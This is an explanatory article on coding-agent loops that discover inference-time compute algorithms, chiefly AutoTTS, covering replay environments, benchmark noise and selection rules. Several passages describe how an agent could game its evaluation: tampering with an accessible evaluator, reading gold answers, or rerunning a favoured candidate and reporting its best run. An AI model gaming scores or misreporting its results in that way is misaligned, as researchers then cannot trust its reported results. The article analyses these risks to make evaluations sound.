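# Using coding agents in loops to discover algorithms, and choosing which result to trust

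## What the loop does and what it searches for

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands. Researchers have begun to run such agents in loops to discover algorithms. The agent writes a program, a test scores it, and the agent uses the result to write a better one. *LLMs Improving LLMs* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this loop to language models themselves. Its system, AutoTTS, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which took five rounds to produce a new method for allocating compute while a language model reasons about a problem. The search cost $39.9 and took 160 minutes. In most of the paper's comparisons, the new method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and compute than methods written by people.

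### The loop and its three roles

In each round, the agent writes a candidate, which is one version of the algorithm. A separate piece of code, the evaluator, runs the candidate on a set of problems and returns a score. The loop adds the candidate and its score to a record. In the next round, the agent reads that record, works out what went wrong and revises. The last step, after the final round, is to choose one candidate as the result.

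AutoTTS follows this outline closely. Claude Code reads the earlier candidates along with their accuracy, cost and execution traces (step-by-step logs of what a candidate did on each problem), then rewrites a single Python class. Two months earlier, *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop with Claude Code to improve harnesses, the code around a language model that determines what information the model stores and sees. A typical run tested about 60 candidates over 20 rounds, compared with five candidates in AutoTTS. Both loops need an algorithm that can be written as a program and a score that a computer can calculate without a person's help.

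A loop has to propose candidates, score them and choose one, and different people or programs can do each job. In AutoTTS, Claude Code proposes candidates, code outside the candidate does the official scoring, and a fixed rule chooses the candidate with the highest accuracy on the search problems. *From Pareto to Preference* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles more strictly in PersonTTS, which builds on AutoTTS. The PersonTTS agent submits one candidate per round but doesn't run or score it. Outside code does both, and a new candidate replaces the current best only if its score is strictly higher.

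An agent can also hold several roles at once. The AutoTTS prompt encourages Claude Code to try different versions of one part of its program in a local sandbox, plot how each performs, and keep the simplest one that does well. The agent may therefore do some scoring and choosing within a round before the official evaluation starts. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives the agent a larger role. Its agent decides which past candidates to revisit and which directions to abandon, work that a human-designed search algorithm did in most earlier systems. To keep scoring out of the agent's control, a server evaluates each submission in isolation from the agent's sandbox.

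The risks depend on which roles the agent holds. If it only proposes candidates, it cannot tamper with the scores, but the best of many scores will still partly reflect luck. If it can access the evaluator, it can raise a candidate's score without making the candidate better at its intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found and corrected several evaluators from earlier work that allowed this. An agent that picks or reports the final candidate can bias the result even when every score is correct, for example by testing one candidate more often than the others and reporting its best run.

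### Spending compute while a model answers

AutoTTS searches for inference-time algorithms, also called test-time scaling (TTS) methods. These algorithms control how a trained model uses compute while it answers, without changing the model. They set how many attempts the model makes, how long each one runs, and how the attempts are combined into one answer.

A majority vote is the simplest case. A language model generates text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different chains of reasoning. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a word problem about a woman who sells her leftover eggs at $2 each. Suppose the model answers three times. Two attempts reach $18 by different reasoning and the other makes a mistake and gives a different figure, so the vote returns $18.

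The method relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than faulty ones, because faulty reasoning goes wrong in different ways. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Generating 40 samples takes roughly 40 times as much compute as generating one, and much later work has tried to reach the same accuracy with less.

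Zheng and colleagues describe such methods by their width and depth. Width is the number of reasoning paths, or branches, that the model generates for a question. Depth is the length of each branch in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The total compute, measured in tokens, is roughly the combined length of all branches. In AutoTTS, the agent writes a controller, a program that decides when to start, extend or drop a branch and when to stop altogether. The controller can judge an unfinished branch by using a probe, which reads the answer the branch would give if it stopped now.

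Deciding well how to use a token budget can bring considerable gains. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which came out three months before AutoTTS and has the same first author, measured how accuracy varies with width and depth. Different ways of splitting the same token budget gave substantially different accuracy. On average, the answer that won the final vote first took the lead 31% of the way through the longest branch, so much of the remaining generation was redundant.

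Stopping early is also risky, because shallow readings can mislead. On the AutoTTS project page, Zheng and colleagues replay a geometry problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME25). The correct answer is 104, but the controller from the first round stops too soon and returns 196. After further rewrites, the controller runs long enough to reach 104.

### Four methods written by hand

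AutoTTS competes with four methods from the literature, and each takes a different path across the map of width and depth.

In self-consistency with 64 paths (SC@64), the model generates 64 branches, runs each one to its end, and returns the most common answer. Width and depth are both at their maximum, whether the question is easy or hard.

Adaptive consistency (ASC), introduced by Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, reduces width, the number of branches sampled. It samples one full-length branch at a time and stops once the leading answer is likely enough to be the more probable of the top two. If the leader has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up *v*₂, ASC estimates this likelihood as the probability that a Beta(*v*₁ + 1, *v*₂ + 1) variable exceeds one half, and stops when the estimate passes 0.95. Ten votes split 8–1–1 give about 0.99, so sampling stops, while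 a 4–4–2 split gives 0.5, so it continues. On easy questions ASC needs few samples, because four identical answers at the start already give 0.97.

Early-stopping self-consistency (ESC), introduced in *Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), divides the 64 samples into windows of eight and stops as soon as all eight answers in a window agree. If no window agrees, it votes over all 64. Requiring all eight to agree makes it unlikely that ESC stops on an answer other than the model's most frequent one. Any such answer has a probability of at most one half, so the chance that it fills a given window is at most (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4 needed an average of 42.4 samples instead of 64 and lost no accuracy. But all eight answers rarely agree when the problems are hard for the model. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B on AIME24, the 2024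 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, ESC saved only about 2% of the tokens.

ASC and ESC both run each branch to its full length. Parallel-Probe adjusts the length of branches as well as their number. It starts all 64 branches together and probes each one every 500 tokens. It drops a branch that disagrees with the current majority for a set number of consecutive probes, and it stops all branches once the majority answer has stayed the same for a set number of probes. During an initial warm-up it does neither, because early majorities are unstable. When Zheng and colleagues removed the warm-up, average accuracy on Qwen3-0.6B fell from 25.8% to 23.5%.

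The same experiments show how much computation each method uses. The figures below are averages for the larger model, Qwen3-8B, over three sets of competition problems: AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25 (the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament). Sequential tokens are those the model must generate one after another, and their number is a proxy for waiting time.

| Method | Width | Depth | Accuracy | Sequential tokens | Total tokens |
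|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC@64 | Always 64 | Full | 68.6% | 31,900 | 1,100,700 |
| ASC | Grows by one until the lead is safe | Full | 68.6% | 399,100 | 399,100 |
| ESC | Grows by eight until a window agrees | Full | 68.6% | 133,900 | 771,500 |
| Parallel-Probe | Starts at 64 and shrinks | Ends when the majority is stable | 68.5% | 21,600 | 824,900 |

Accuracy barely differs between the methods. ASC uses by far the fewest tokens, but it takes more than twelve times as long as SC@64 because each branch has to finish before the next one starts. Parallel-Probe has the shortest wait and saves a quarter of the tokens. Which method looks best therefore depends on what is measured. The AutoTTS score counts only accuracy and total tokens, so it doesn't reward a short wait, and ASC is harder to beat on tokens than SC@64. Wang and colleagues changed this in PersonTTS, where the score is the share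 of test runs that meet all of a user's limits on accuracy, waiting time and cost.

### Search set and held-out set

The search set is the set of problems whose scores guide the loop. A held-out set consists of problems whose scores are used neither to guide the loop nor to choose the final candidate. The second condition matters because choosing a winner by its score on a set of problems tends to make that score too high, even if the agent never saw the problems.

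AutoTTS uses AIME24 as its search set, which the evaluator runs with four Qwen3 models of different sizes, and holds out AIME25 and HMMT25. It chooses the final controller using AIME24 alone, so the results on the other two are a fairer measure of how well the controller works on new problems.

Whether a benchmark is held out depends on the search. PersonTTS includes AIME25 in its search set and holds out AIME26, so its AIME25 scores are not held-out results, unlike those in AutoTTS.

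Other teams put another set between the two. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a study of what harness optimisation improves, selects a harness by its performance on a validation set, then measures it on a separate test set. Only the test set is strictly held out, since the validation set is used to choose the harness. Lee and colleagues keep test results away from the proposing agent and run the final test on the group of candidates that offer the best available trade-offs between accuracy and cost. Anyone who then picked one of these candidates by its test score would need fresh problems to measure it fairly, because the test set would have been used to choose it.

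### Earlier forms of automated search

The idea of searching for algorithms by machine predates language models that can write them. Automated machine learning searched for network designs and settings. FunSearch, which appeared in 2024, had a language model alter short fragments of code, guided by a single score. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that FunSearch went through 2,000,000 programs for one mathematical construction. ADAS, also from 2024, applied program search to the design of AI agents. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 with a population of programs that a language model mutates and an evaluator scores (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). In most such systems, the model returned one piece of code per request and kept no memory of the search. Command-line agents such as Claude Code, which arrived in 2025, can run and correct their own code. *Effective Harness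 Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) centres its design on this difference. Lee and colleagues think that having such an agent propose candidates became practical only around early 2026, after the agents had become much more capable.

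## Building an environment that can test candidates cheaply

Testing an inference-time algorithm normally requires running the model, which takes a lot of compute. With Qwen3-8B, a majority vote over 64 branches uses about 911,000 tokens per AIME24 problem, or 27 million for the benchmark's 30 problems. A search loop would need a similar number of tokens for every candidate on every model, and again for each repeat run to average out luck.

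AutoTTS generates all the reasoning once, before the search begins, and tests every candidate controller on the stored results. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a change in researchers' work, from writing the algorithm to building an environment in which an agent searches for one. The environment defines what a controller can see and do, how much compute each step uses, and what counts as success.

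### What a controller sees and does

AutoTTS measures reasoning in fixed-length intervals, which are 500 tokens in the experiments. A branch has an intermediate answer at the end of each interval, but the controller receives that answer only if it probes the branch.

At step *t*, the controller's information is the state

*s*ₜ = (*q*, *m*ₜ, *I*ₜ, *ℓ*ₜ, *Z*ₜ, Ωₜ).

Here *q* is the question, *m* is the number of branches opened so far, and *I* is the set of branches still active. The list *ℓ* gives the depth of each branch in intervals, *Z* holds the text generated so far, and Ω holds the probe readings taken so far. The state excludes readings that the controller hasn't requested, so the controller cannot use them to make decisions.

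From any state, the controller can choose among five actions.

| Action | Effect | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| BRANCH | Opens a new branch and generates its first interval | 1 |
| CONTINUE(*i*) | Extends branch *i* by one interval | 1 |
| PROBE(*i*) | Reveals the current answer of branch *i* | *κ* |
| PRUNE(*i*) | Stops work on branch *i* but keeps what it has produced | 0 |
| ANSWER | Ends the run and combines the branches into one answer | 0 |

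The cost of a state follows from the table:

Cost(*s*) = Σ *ℓ*ᵢ + *κ*|Ω|.

This is the total number of intervals generated across all branches, plus *κ* for each probe reading. Pruning a branch stops it from adding to the total but does not subtract what it has already added. Zheng and colleagues set *κ* to zero when probing takes little enough compute to ignore.

A controller *π* is a program that takes the state and a budget parameter *β*, a single number that governs how freely it spends, and returns the next action. It can also bring its own rule for combining the branches at the end. The objective is to find the controller and the value of *β* that maximise

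E[ **1**{*ŷ* = *y*} − *γC* ],

the average over questions of correctness minus a charge for compute. The first term is 1 if the final answer *ŷ* matches the correct answer *y*, and 0 if it doesn't. *C* is the cost of the run, and *γ* is the price of one interval in units of accuracy. At *γ* = 0.001, for example, a controller that spends ten more intervals per question has to gain one percentage point of accuracy to break even.

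This formula describes the aim, but AutoTTS doesn't calculate it or give *γ* a value. Its evaluator reports accuracy and tokens separately, and the agent weighs one against the other when it revises its program. The rule for picking the final controller uses only accuracy. Two people who weigh tokens against accuracy differently could therefore reasonably prefer different controllers from the same search.

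The code Claude Code works with is also simpler than the formal version. One function opens a branch and another extends an existing one. Both generate a chunk of tokens and return the current answer. There is no separate pruning function, since a controller can drop a branch by no longer extending it. Another function runs a whole branch at once and returns only its final answer, which is what ASC and ESC need. None of these functions returns the reasoning text, so in practice controllers work from answers, branch lengths and token counts.

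### Storing the reasoning in advance

The replay environment follows a protocol from the earlier Parallel-Probe work. For each problem and model, Zheng and colleagues independently sample 128 reasoning paths at temperature 0.7 (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). They run every path to its end, cut it into 500-token segments, and record an intermediate answer at each cut. To get that answer, they insert a marker that ends the model's thinking and a short phrase that introduces a final answer, then let the model write the answer.

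The answers for each problem and model form a grid with one row per path and one column per probe point. The rows vary in length because a few paths run much longer than the rest. With 30 problems and four Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), the AIME24 search set needs 15,360 paths. The two held-out sets, AIME25 and HMMT25, together need another 30,720.

When a controller runs in this environment, each action looks up an entry in the grid. Extending a branch moves one column to the right and adds 500 to the token count, but no model generates anything. Zheng and colleagues report zero model calls during evaluation.

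By the paper's token counts, generating the AIME24 paths for all four models takes about 230 million tokens. Running the final controller live at *β* = 1 would take about 58 million tokens for one pass over the same problems and models, so generating the stored paths takes roughly as many tokens as four live passes. AutoTTS evaluates a controller 64 times for each setting, which would take about 3.7 billion tokens if done live, and each round tests several values of *β*. The reported $39.9 covers the discovery run, which starts after the paths have been generated.

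Replay also makes comparisons fairer. If two controllers ran live, one might do better because the model happened to produce better reasoning for it. In the replay environment, both use the same pool of paths, so any difference comes from their rules and from which paths are drawn. Rerunning a controller on the same draw also gives the same result, so the agent can trace a wrong answer to the decision that caused it.

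### One controller worked by hand

An invented example shows how a replay produces a score. The store holds three branches for one question, each with four probe points, and the correct answer is 12.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Branch 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Branch 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The controller opens all three branches and probes every active branch at each point. From point 2 onwards, it drops any branch that disagrees with the majority. It answers once the majority has been the same at two points in a row.

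At point 1 the readings are 7, 12 and 7, so the majority is 7. The controller has used three intervals. At point 2 the readings are 12, 12 and 7, so the majority changes to 12. The controller has now used six intervals, and it drops branch 3. It extends the other two branches to point 3, where both readings are still 12. The majority has held for two points, so the controller returns 12, which is correct.

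The final depths are 3, 3 and 2, so the branches used 8 intervals in total, or 4,000 tokens. The controller also took eight readings, which add 8*κ* if probing is counted. It took no readings at point 4, and none of its readings showed that branch 3 would have stayed at 7.

The same grid can score other controllers. One that stops at the first majority gives the wrong answer, 7, after three intervals. A full vote runs all the branches to the end and gives the answer 12, using 12 intervals. Which of the three controllers is best depends on *γ*.

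| Controller | Answer | Cost | Score at *γ* = 0.01 | Score at *γ* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the first majority | 7 | 3 | −0.03 | −0.75 |
| Drop and wait for stability | 12 | 8 | 0.92 | −1.00 |
| Full vote | 12 | 12 | 0.88 | −2.00 |

The example controller has the best score at the lower value of *γ*. Once *γ* passes 0.2, the penalty for its five extra intervals exceeds the reward for a correct answer, and the hasty controller scores best even though its answer is wrong. An evaluator that penalises compute too heavily will reward programs that stop too early.

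### What the store cannot hold

Replay gives the right result here because none of the five actions changes the text of a branch. A controller sets only how many paths to read and how far to read along each one. In the example, dropping branch 3 would not have changed branch 1, so the stored version of branch 1 can be used in place of a live one. The environment cannot test methods that do change the text.

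The store can't be used to test a controller that sends the model a new prompt, such as a request to check its units or try another approach, because the model's response wouldn't be in the store. It can't be used to test tree search either, because tree search generates several continuations of a promising partial path and the store has only one for each path. It also can't be used to test branches that react to one another, such as a branch that reads a summary of what the others have found, because the model wrote the stored paths independently.

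The interface gives an AutoTTS controller only answers, so the controller also can't use the model's confidence in its own tokens. Other researchers have built methods that use this confidence to stop or weight branches.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that many methods, including tree search and verifier-guided refinement, can't be described by width and depth alone, and they suggest richer environments as future work. The agent can find new rules for when to stop and which branches to extend, but the actions people chose for the environment limit what kind of algorithm it can find. A good result from AutoTTS is therefore evidence about the best rules for allocating tokens across independent branches, but it doesn't show whether another kind of method would do better.

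Researchers can enlarge a store by generating paths for every option they want to include. *AutoCRAT* (2026) does this for a controller that adjusts both randomness and compute during reasoning. It collects runs under a fixed grid of settings, then trains the controller on them without generating more. Its score has the same form as the AutoTTS objective, correctness minus *λ* times token use, but it compares each run's token use with that of other runs on the same problem, so a run isn't penalised simply because its problem is hard and needs long reasoning. But each new setting multiplies the number of runs to generate.

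### Sixty-four draws, thirty problems

AutoTTS evaluates each controller 64 times, each time drawing a random subset of the 128 paths for every problem, and averages the results. Without this averaging, the scores would be very unstable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three maths benchmarks and found that accuracy from single answers had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs. The variation was largest on the smallest benchmarks, including AIME24.

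The 64 draws overlap, so they are not independent experiments. A controller that opens 64 branches uses half the pool each time, so any two draws share 32 paths on average. More draws would bring the score closer to the controller's average over these 128 paths, which is a good estimate of how the controller would do on these problems with freshly generated reasoning.

How it would do on other problems is a separate matter. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark score into two parts:

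total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Prediction variance arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it. Data variance arises because the benchmark contains one set of questions when another set would have been equally suitable. Repeating the test on the same questions neither reduces nor reveals data variance.

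A controller that always solves 24 of the 30 problems and never solves the other six would score exactly 80% on every draw. The 64 draws would agree perfectly, so the result would look precise. But if the 30 problems are a random sample from a larger population, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 percentage points, and running 6,400 draws would not reduce it.

AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25 each have 30 problems, according to the evaluation protocol of *Shuffled OPSD* (2026), a study of model training, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a family of training methods, warns that a three-point gain from one run on AIME is usually noise. If a controller gains one problem on one model, the average over four models rises by only 0.8 points. Averaging removes less noise than this suggests, though, because all four models answer the same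 30 problems, and an unusual problem can shift all of their scores together.

Comparing two controllers on the same problems is more reliable than relying on either score alone, because a hard problem tends to be hard for both. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 questions. If two models' scores are treated as independent, they must differ by about 11 points before the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models question by question, and averaging over repeated answers, lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. AutoTTS runs all its methods on the same problems and the same pools of paths, so its data would support this analysis. Small differences would still be hard to establish, however, because it has fewer than a fifth as many problems as HumanEval.

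Using AIME24 as the search set adds another uncertainty. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that some AIME24 problem statements appear in the data used to train language models, and that some models can complete half of them from memory. If a model partly remembers an answer, its branches may agree sooner than they would on a new problem, and a controller tuned on such branches could learn to stop too early. The scores don't show whether this happened. With a vote over 64 branches, Qwen3-1.7B gets 72.5% on AIME24 and only 44.4% on AIME25, which fits memorisation, but Qwen3-0.6B does better on AIME25 than on AIME24.

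### Adding model choice, refinement, time and price

AutoTTS fixes the model before the controller starts, and it counts only tokens. PersonTTS (October 2026) keeps the replay approach but gives the controller more to decide. Wang and colleagues generated paths with six Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 32B parameters. Each path has an initial reasoning stage and up to five self-refinement stages, in which the model receives feedback on its answer and tries to improve it.

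The controller again has five actions. It can open *n* branches with a chosen model *m*, continue a set of branches, refine branches whose current stage has ended, prune a branch, or finish. A branch keeps the model it started with. The AutoTTS store could not represent refinement, because refinement changes what a model writes. Here, the store already contains the refined text for every path that needs it. This requires a much larger store. The PersonTTS benchmarks contain 150 problems, so 128 paths for each problem and model come to 115,200 paths, compared with about 46,000 in the main AutoTTS experiments.

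The environment also calculates waiting time from the timings recorded when the models generated the paths. It adds up the times of steps that run one after another, while branches that run in parallel take as long as the slowest one. Three branches that need 10, 12 and 20 seconds take 42 seconds in sequence and 20 in parallel. These times are simulated, and a busy server could be slower.

PersonTTS measures compute by counting every token used for thinking, probing and feedback, weighted by the model's size relative to Qwen3-8B. A token from the 32B model counts as 4 units, and one from the 0.6B model counts as 0.075. Probes now count too, at about 30 tokens each. In the worked example above, the eight readings would add 240 tokens to the 4,000 used for reasoning, an increase of 6%.

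PersonTTS gives each user a profile of three limits, *u* = (*a*, *L*, *C*), instead of a single trade-off between accuracy and cost. The limits are a minimum accuracy, a maximum waiting time for any question, and a maximum average cost per question. No real users took part. Wang and colleagues ran 1,260 simple configurations on the search problems and drew the limits from the range of results, which produced both easy and demanding profiles.

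The evaluator then runs the controller on the full problem set 1,000 times, each time with a different random seed that changes the order in which it draws the stored paths. The joint satisfaction rate is the share of these runs that meet all three limits:

JSR = (number of runs with accuracy ≥ *a*, longest wait ≤ *L* and average cost ≤ *C*) / (number of runs).

All three conditions have to hold in the same run, so the rate can't be calculated from averages alone. Wang and colleagues show this with invented results for two controllers over three runs. The limits are an accuracy of at least 0.75, a wait of at most 3.5 and a cost of at most 2.

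| Run | Controller A: accuracy, wait, cost | Meets all limits | Controller B: accuracy, wait, cost | Meets all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 1 | Yes | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 1, 3, 1 | Yes | 1, 3, 3 | No |
| 3 | 0.5, 1, 3 | No | 0.5, 2, 1 | No |

Both controllers have the same average accuracy, wait and cost, and they meet each limit equally often. But the joint satisfaction rate, the share of runs that meet every limit, is two thirds for controller A and only one third for controller B. A misses the cost and accuracy limits in the same run, while B misses them in two different runs.

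Under this measure, a whole run fails if its slowest question exceeds the time limit by even a second, regardless of how well the run does on the other questions. This suits a user with a firm deadline. A score like the AutoTTS objective, in which higher accuracy can offset higher compute use, is better for a user who would wait another second for a better answer.

The 1,000 seeds reorder the paths but keep the same problems, so a rate of 95% means that the controller met the limits under 95% of the orderings tested. It doesn't give the chance of meeting them on new problems, and the rates do fall on held-out problems. PersonTTS uses 60 AIME problems for its search, so each is worth 1.7 points of accuracy. If a controller is just above its accuracy limit, replacing one problem with a harder one could make it fail in nearly all 1,000 runs.

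## Running the rounds: what the agent reads, writes and is told

Once the replay environment is ready, AutoTTS runs five rounds of the same kind. Zheng and colleagues published the full prompt that Claude Code receives at the start of each round. It covers what the agent should read, what it may change and what kind of algorithm to look for.

### One round from start to finish

Each round begins by restoring a file named method.py to its original state. The file contains working versions of ASC, ESC and Parallel-Probe, some shared functions for counting votes, and an unfinished class named OptimalController, which the agent has to complete. The reset removes the agent's previous attempt from the file, so earlier ideas carry over only through an archive.

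The archive has a folder for the hand-written methods and one for each earlier round. A round's folder contains the exact code the evaluator ran, the controller's accuracy and cost with each model, and a trace for every question. The prompt lists twelve steps. The agent first reads the code for the environment and the evaluator, then the hand-written methods and their results, then the latest few rounds. It summarises what earlier controllers tried and where they failed, then proposes a new one. After writing the code, it explains how it chose the internal settings, which alternatives it tried and what could go wrong.

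The evaluator then tests the new controller at several values of the budget parameter β, which gives a curve of accuracy against tokens. The loop saves the curve, the code and the traces in a new folder before the next round.

Claude Code also writes the code that produces the traces. Its controller has to log each decision, such as opening branches, dropping one or checking whether to stop. A logging mistake could therefore mislead the agent in the next round. The final controller has a small logging mistake. If it requests three more steps on a branch and the branch ends after one, it still logs three. This doesn't change the score, because the environment counts tokens separately.

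### Which rules the set-up enforces

The prompt lists many constraints. The software enforces some of them, while the others hold only if the agent follows instructions.

| Constraint | What the set-up does | What depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| At most 64 branches | The paper describes no outside limit | The controller must stop itself at 64 |
| Only β may vary from outside | The evaluator passes β and nothing else | Every other setting must follow from β |
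| A larger β means more spending | Testing several values would expose a failure | The formulas must point the right way |
| A new mechanism | Nothing | The controller must differ meaningfully from ASC, ESC and Parallel-Probe |
| No edits to the evaluator, data or shared functions | The reset restores the shared functions in method.py | The agent must leave the other files alone |
| No use of the correct answers | The functions for running branches don't return them | The agent must not look them up or write them into the code |

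The last two rows matter most for trusting the scores. Claude Code works in the same code base as the evaluator, and Zheng and colleagues describe no file permissions that would stop it from editing the evaluator. The agent may also compare versions in its local sandbox. To measure their accuracy, it needs some way to score them against the correct answers, and only an instruction not to "peek at gold answers" keeps it from reading those answers. The published controller contains no stored answers and uses at most 64 branches, so there is no sign that the agent broke either rule. Sandbox trials are harder to check because they are recorded only if the agent mentions them.

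Other loops rely less on the agent following instructions. In PersonTTS, as Wang and colleagues describe it, outside code checks each submission before running it and removes sensitive details from the traces returned to the agent. *HERO* (2026), a study of program generation, reran Meta-Harness with the evaluation examples and reference labels inaccessible during the search. Meta-Harness itself does not leave scoring to the agent. Its released prompt for one benchmark, *meta-harness-terminal-bench-2*, tells the agent that it does not run benchmarks because a separate program does. Lee and colleagues recommend this arrangement mainly for convenience, since they consider running evaluations too simple to be worth giving to the agent.

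The AutoTTS prompt also gives design advice. It warns that early answers are often wrong, rules out controllers that extend every branch equally, and lists possible settings, including a warm-up period, a confidence threshold and a number of disagreements to tolerate before dropping a branch. All three appear in the final controller. Zheng and colleagues advertise "No human in the discovery loop" on the project page, which is accurate for the five rounds, but people had already told the agent a lot about what a good controller should look like.

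### One number for the budget

In preliminary experiments, the agent wrote controllers with up to ten adjustable settings. Trying three values for each of ten settings would give 59,049 combinations, too many to explore in five rounds. The agent instead drifted to extreme values, such as thresholds that dropped branches very early. These controllers used few tokens on the search problems but were not robust.

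Zheng and colleagues responded by allowing one adjustable number, β. The agent writes formulas that calculate the other settings from β, and a larger β must lead to more spending. Three formulas from the final controller show how this works.

| Internal setting | Formula | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most branches it may open | 4 + 60β | 4 | 34 | 64 |
| Steps before it may stop early | 2 + 8β | 2 | 6 | 10 |
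| Confidence needed to stop early | 0.85 + 0.12β | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Changing β moves all the settings together. No value of β gives a controller that opens 64 branches and also stops at a confidence of 0.85. To test that combination, the agent would have to write a new formula.

This makes the evaluator's job much smaller but still leaves the agent considerable freedom. The final controller derives twelve settings from β, more than the ten that caused the original problem. Each formula is a straight line with two constants, so the agent chose 24 numbers, and it is invited in the prompt to tune the formulas in its sandbox. It could still fit those numbers to AIME24. The prompt's instructions to use as few parameters as possible and keep the formulas simple and smooth are meant to prevent this.

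The prompt also specifies that at β = 1 the controller should be slow to stop on an early consensus, avoid dropping branches too soon, and be able to use nearly the whole budget when the answer remains unclear. These instructions directly address the extreme behaviour seen in the preliminary experiments, which makes it harder to test the effect of β alone.

### From the first controller to the last

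Zheng and colleagues plot the controller from each round at β = 1. The first controller saved too many tokens and had low accuracy. In the next round, the agent raised the budget and recovered much of the lost accuracy. In later rounds, it made smaller changes, some to save tokens and others to gain accuracy.

Comments in the final code describe three of the earlier designs. The first opened one new branch at a time, extended all branches equally, and stopped once confidence in the leading answer was high enough. The second gave more steps to branches that agreed with the leading answer and opened new branches when confidence stopped rising. The third added another confidence check, paused some branches, and based the number of new branches on the gap between the top two answers.

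According to these comments, all three judged confidence at a single moment, so a few matching answers early on could make them stop too soon. The final controller uses a moving average of confidence instead. An agent could plausibly learn this from traces, which show when each controller stopped and what information it had at the time. The comments aren't a complete history, since they list three predecessors but the project page labels the final controller as the product of the fifth turn.

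Five controllers are also too few to show how much the agent learned from its history. It might have found an equally good controller in five independent attempts. AutoTTS doesn't compare the full loop with independent attempts, but Lee and colleagues did so for Meta-Harness on a text classification task. With the same number of evaluations, the best candidate from the full loop reached 56.7% accuracy on the search set and the best independent attempt reached 44.2%, so history helped considerably, at least in that setting.

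### How AutoTTS chooses the winner

The published rule picks a controller and a value of β together, using search-set accuracy alone. Elsewhere in the paper, Zheng and colleagues give a different rule, saying that they output the program with the best accuracy–cost trade-off. The prompt gives the agent a third rule, which is to put accuracy first but prefer the controller that uses fewer tokens when accuracy is similar.

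These rules can select different winners. On AIME24, the final controller's accuracy across the four models averages 63.5% at β = 0.5, using about 263,000 tokens per problem, and 65.2% at β = 1, using about 483,000. The published rule selects β = 1. A trade-off rule would select it only if one extra percentage point of accuracy is worth at least about 134,000 tokens per problem.

In the paper's headline results, the 69.5% saving in tokens comes from β = 0.5 and the highest accuracies come from β = 1. A reader who wants both benefits at once can look at the results for a single value of β.

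Choosing β at the same time as the controller also increases the number of options, so there are more chances for a score to come out highest by luck. Five controllers tested at ten values of β, for example, would produce 50 scores. A written selection rule at least stops anyone from choosing by preference after seeing the results, but the rule would be stronger if the paper stated it the same way throughout.

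### What happens without the budget parameter

Zheng and colleagues repeated the search without β, and again without execution traces. The table gives averages over the four models, with β = 1 where it applies.

| Version | AIME24 (search) | AIME25 (held out) | HMMT25 (held out) | Average tokens per problem | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoTTS | 65.2% | 57.6% | 36.5% | 575,500 | $39.9 |
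| Without β | 60.7% | 54.4% | 31.9% | 93,300 | $46.4 |
| Without traces | 64.0% | 56.7% | 34.1% | 824,300 | $30.9 |

Without β, the search produced a controller that used about a sixth of the tokens and was less accurate on all three benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues think the agent overfit, finding thresholds that worked well on the search set but failed on new problems.

Overfitting doesn't explain these numbers very well. An overfitted controller should do well on the search set and worse elsewhere, but this one lost about as much on the search set (4.5 points) as on HMMT25 (4.6), and more than on AIME25 (3.2).

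A comparison with ASC also suggests that the agent did not tune its thresholds too closely to AIME24. ASC, which was in the agent's archive, beats the controller without β by 2.9 points on the search set, 2.2 on AIME25 and 1.9 on HMMT25. If the thresholds had been overfitted, the gap should have grown on the held-out benchmarks, but it shrank. The controller used about a fifth as many tokens as ASC, and some users would accept losing two or three points of accuracy for that saving.

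The result is better evidence that the search collapsed to controllers that use very little compute. The prompt makes accuracy the main objective, yet the agent's controller scored lower than an existing method on the problems used in the search. The selection rule couldn't fix this because it can only choose among controllers the agent has written.

The paper also reports that accuracy on held-out benchmarks fell from 53.1% to 49.0%, but those averages include AIME24, which was not held out. On the two held-out benchmarks alone, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from about 47.1% to 43.2%.

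Three gaps make it hard to say how much β contributed. Zheng and colleagues compare the controllers at very different token budgets. A fairer test would lower β in the full version until it also used about 93,000 tokens, then compare accuracy. They also don't explain which instructions they removed along with β. If they removed the warnings against early stopping too, those may have mattered as much as β. Finally, they report only one result for each version, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if the agent repeated the same search.

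### What execution traces add

Removing the traces had a smaller effect on accuracy, which fell by 1.2 points on AIME24, 0.9 on AIME25 and 2.4 on HMMT25. Average token use rose by 43%. The first two accuracy differences amount to little more than one problem on one model, but the increase in token use is harder to dismiss. Without traces, the agent had each controller's accuracy and token use but couldn't see which decisions had wasted tokens.

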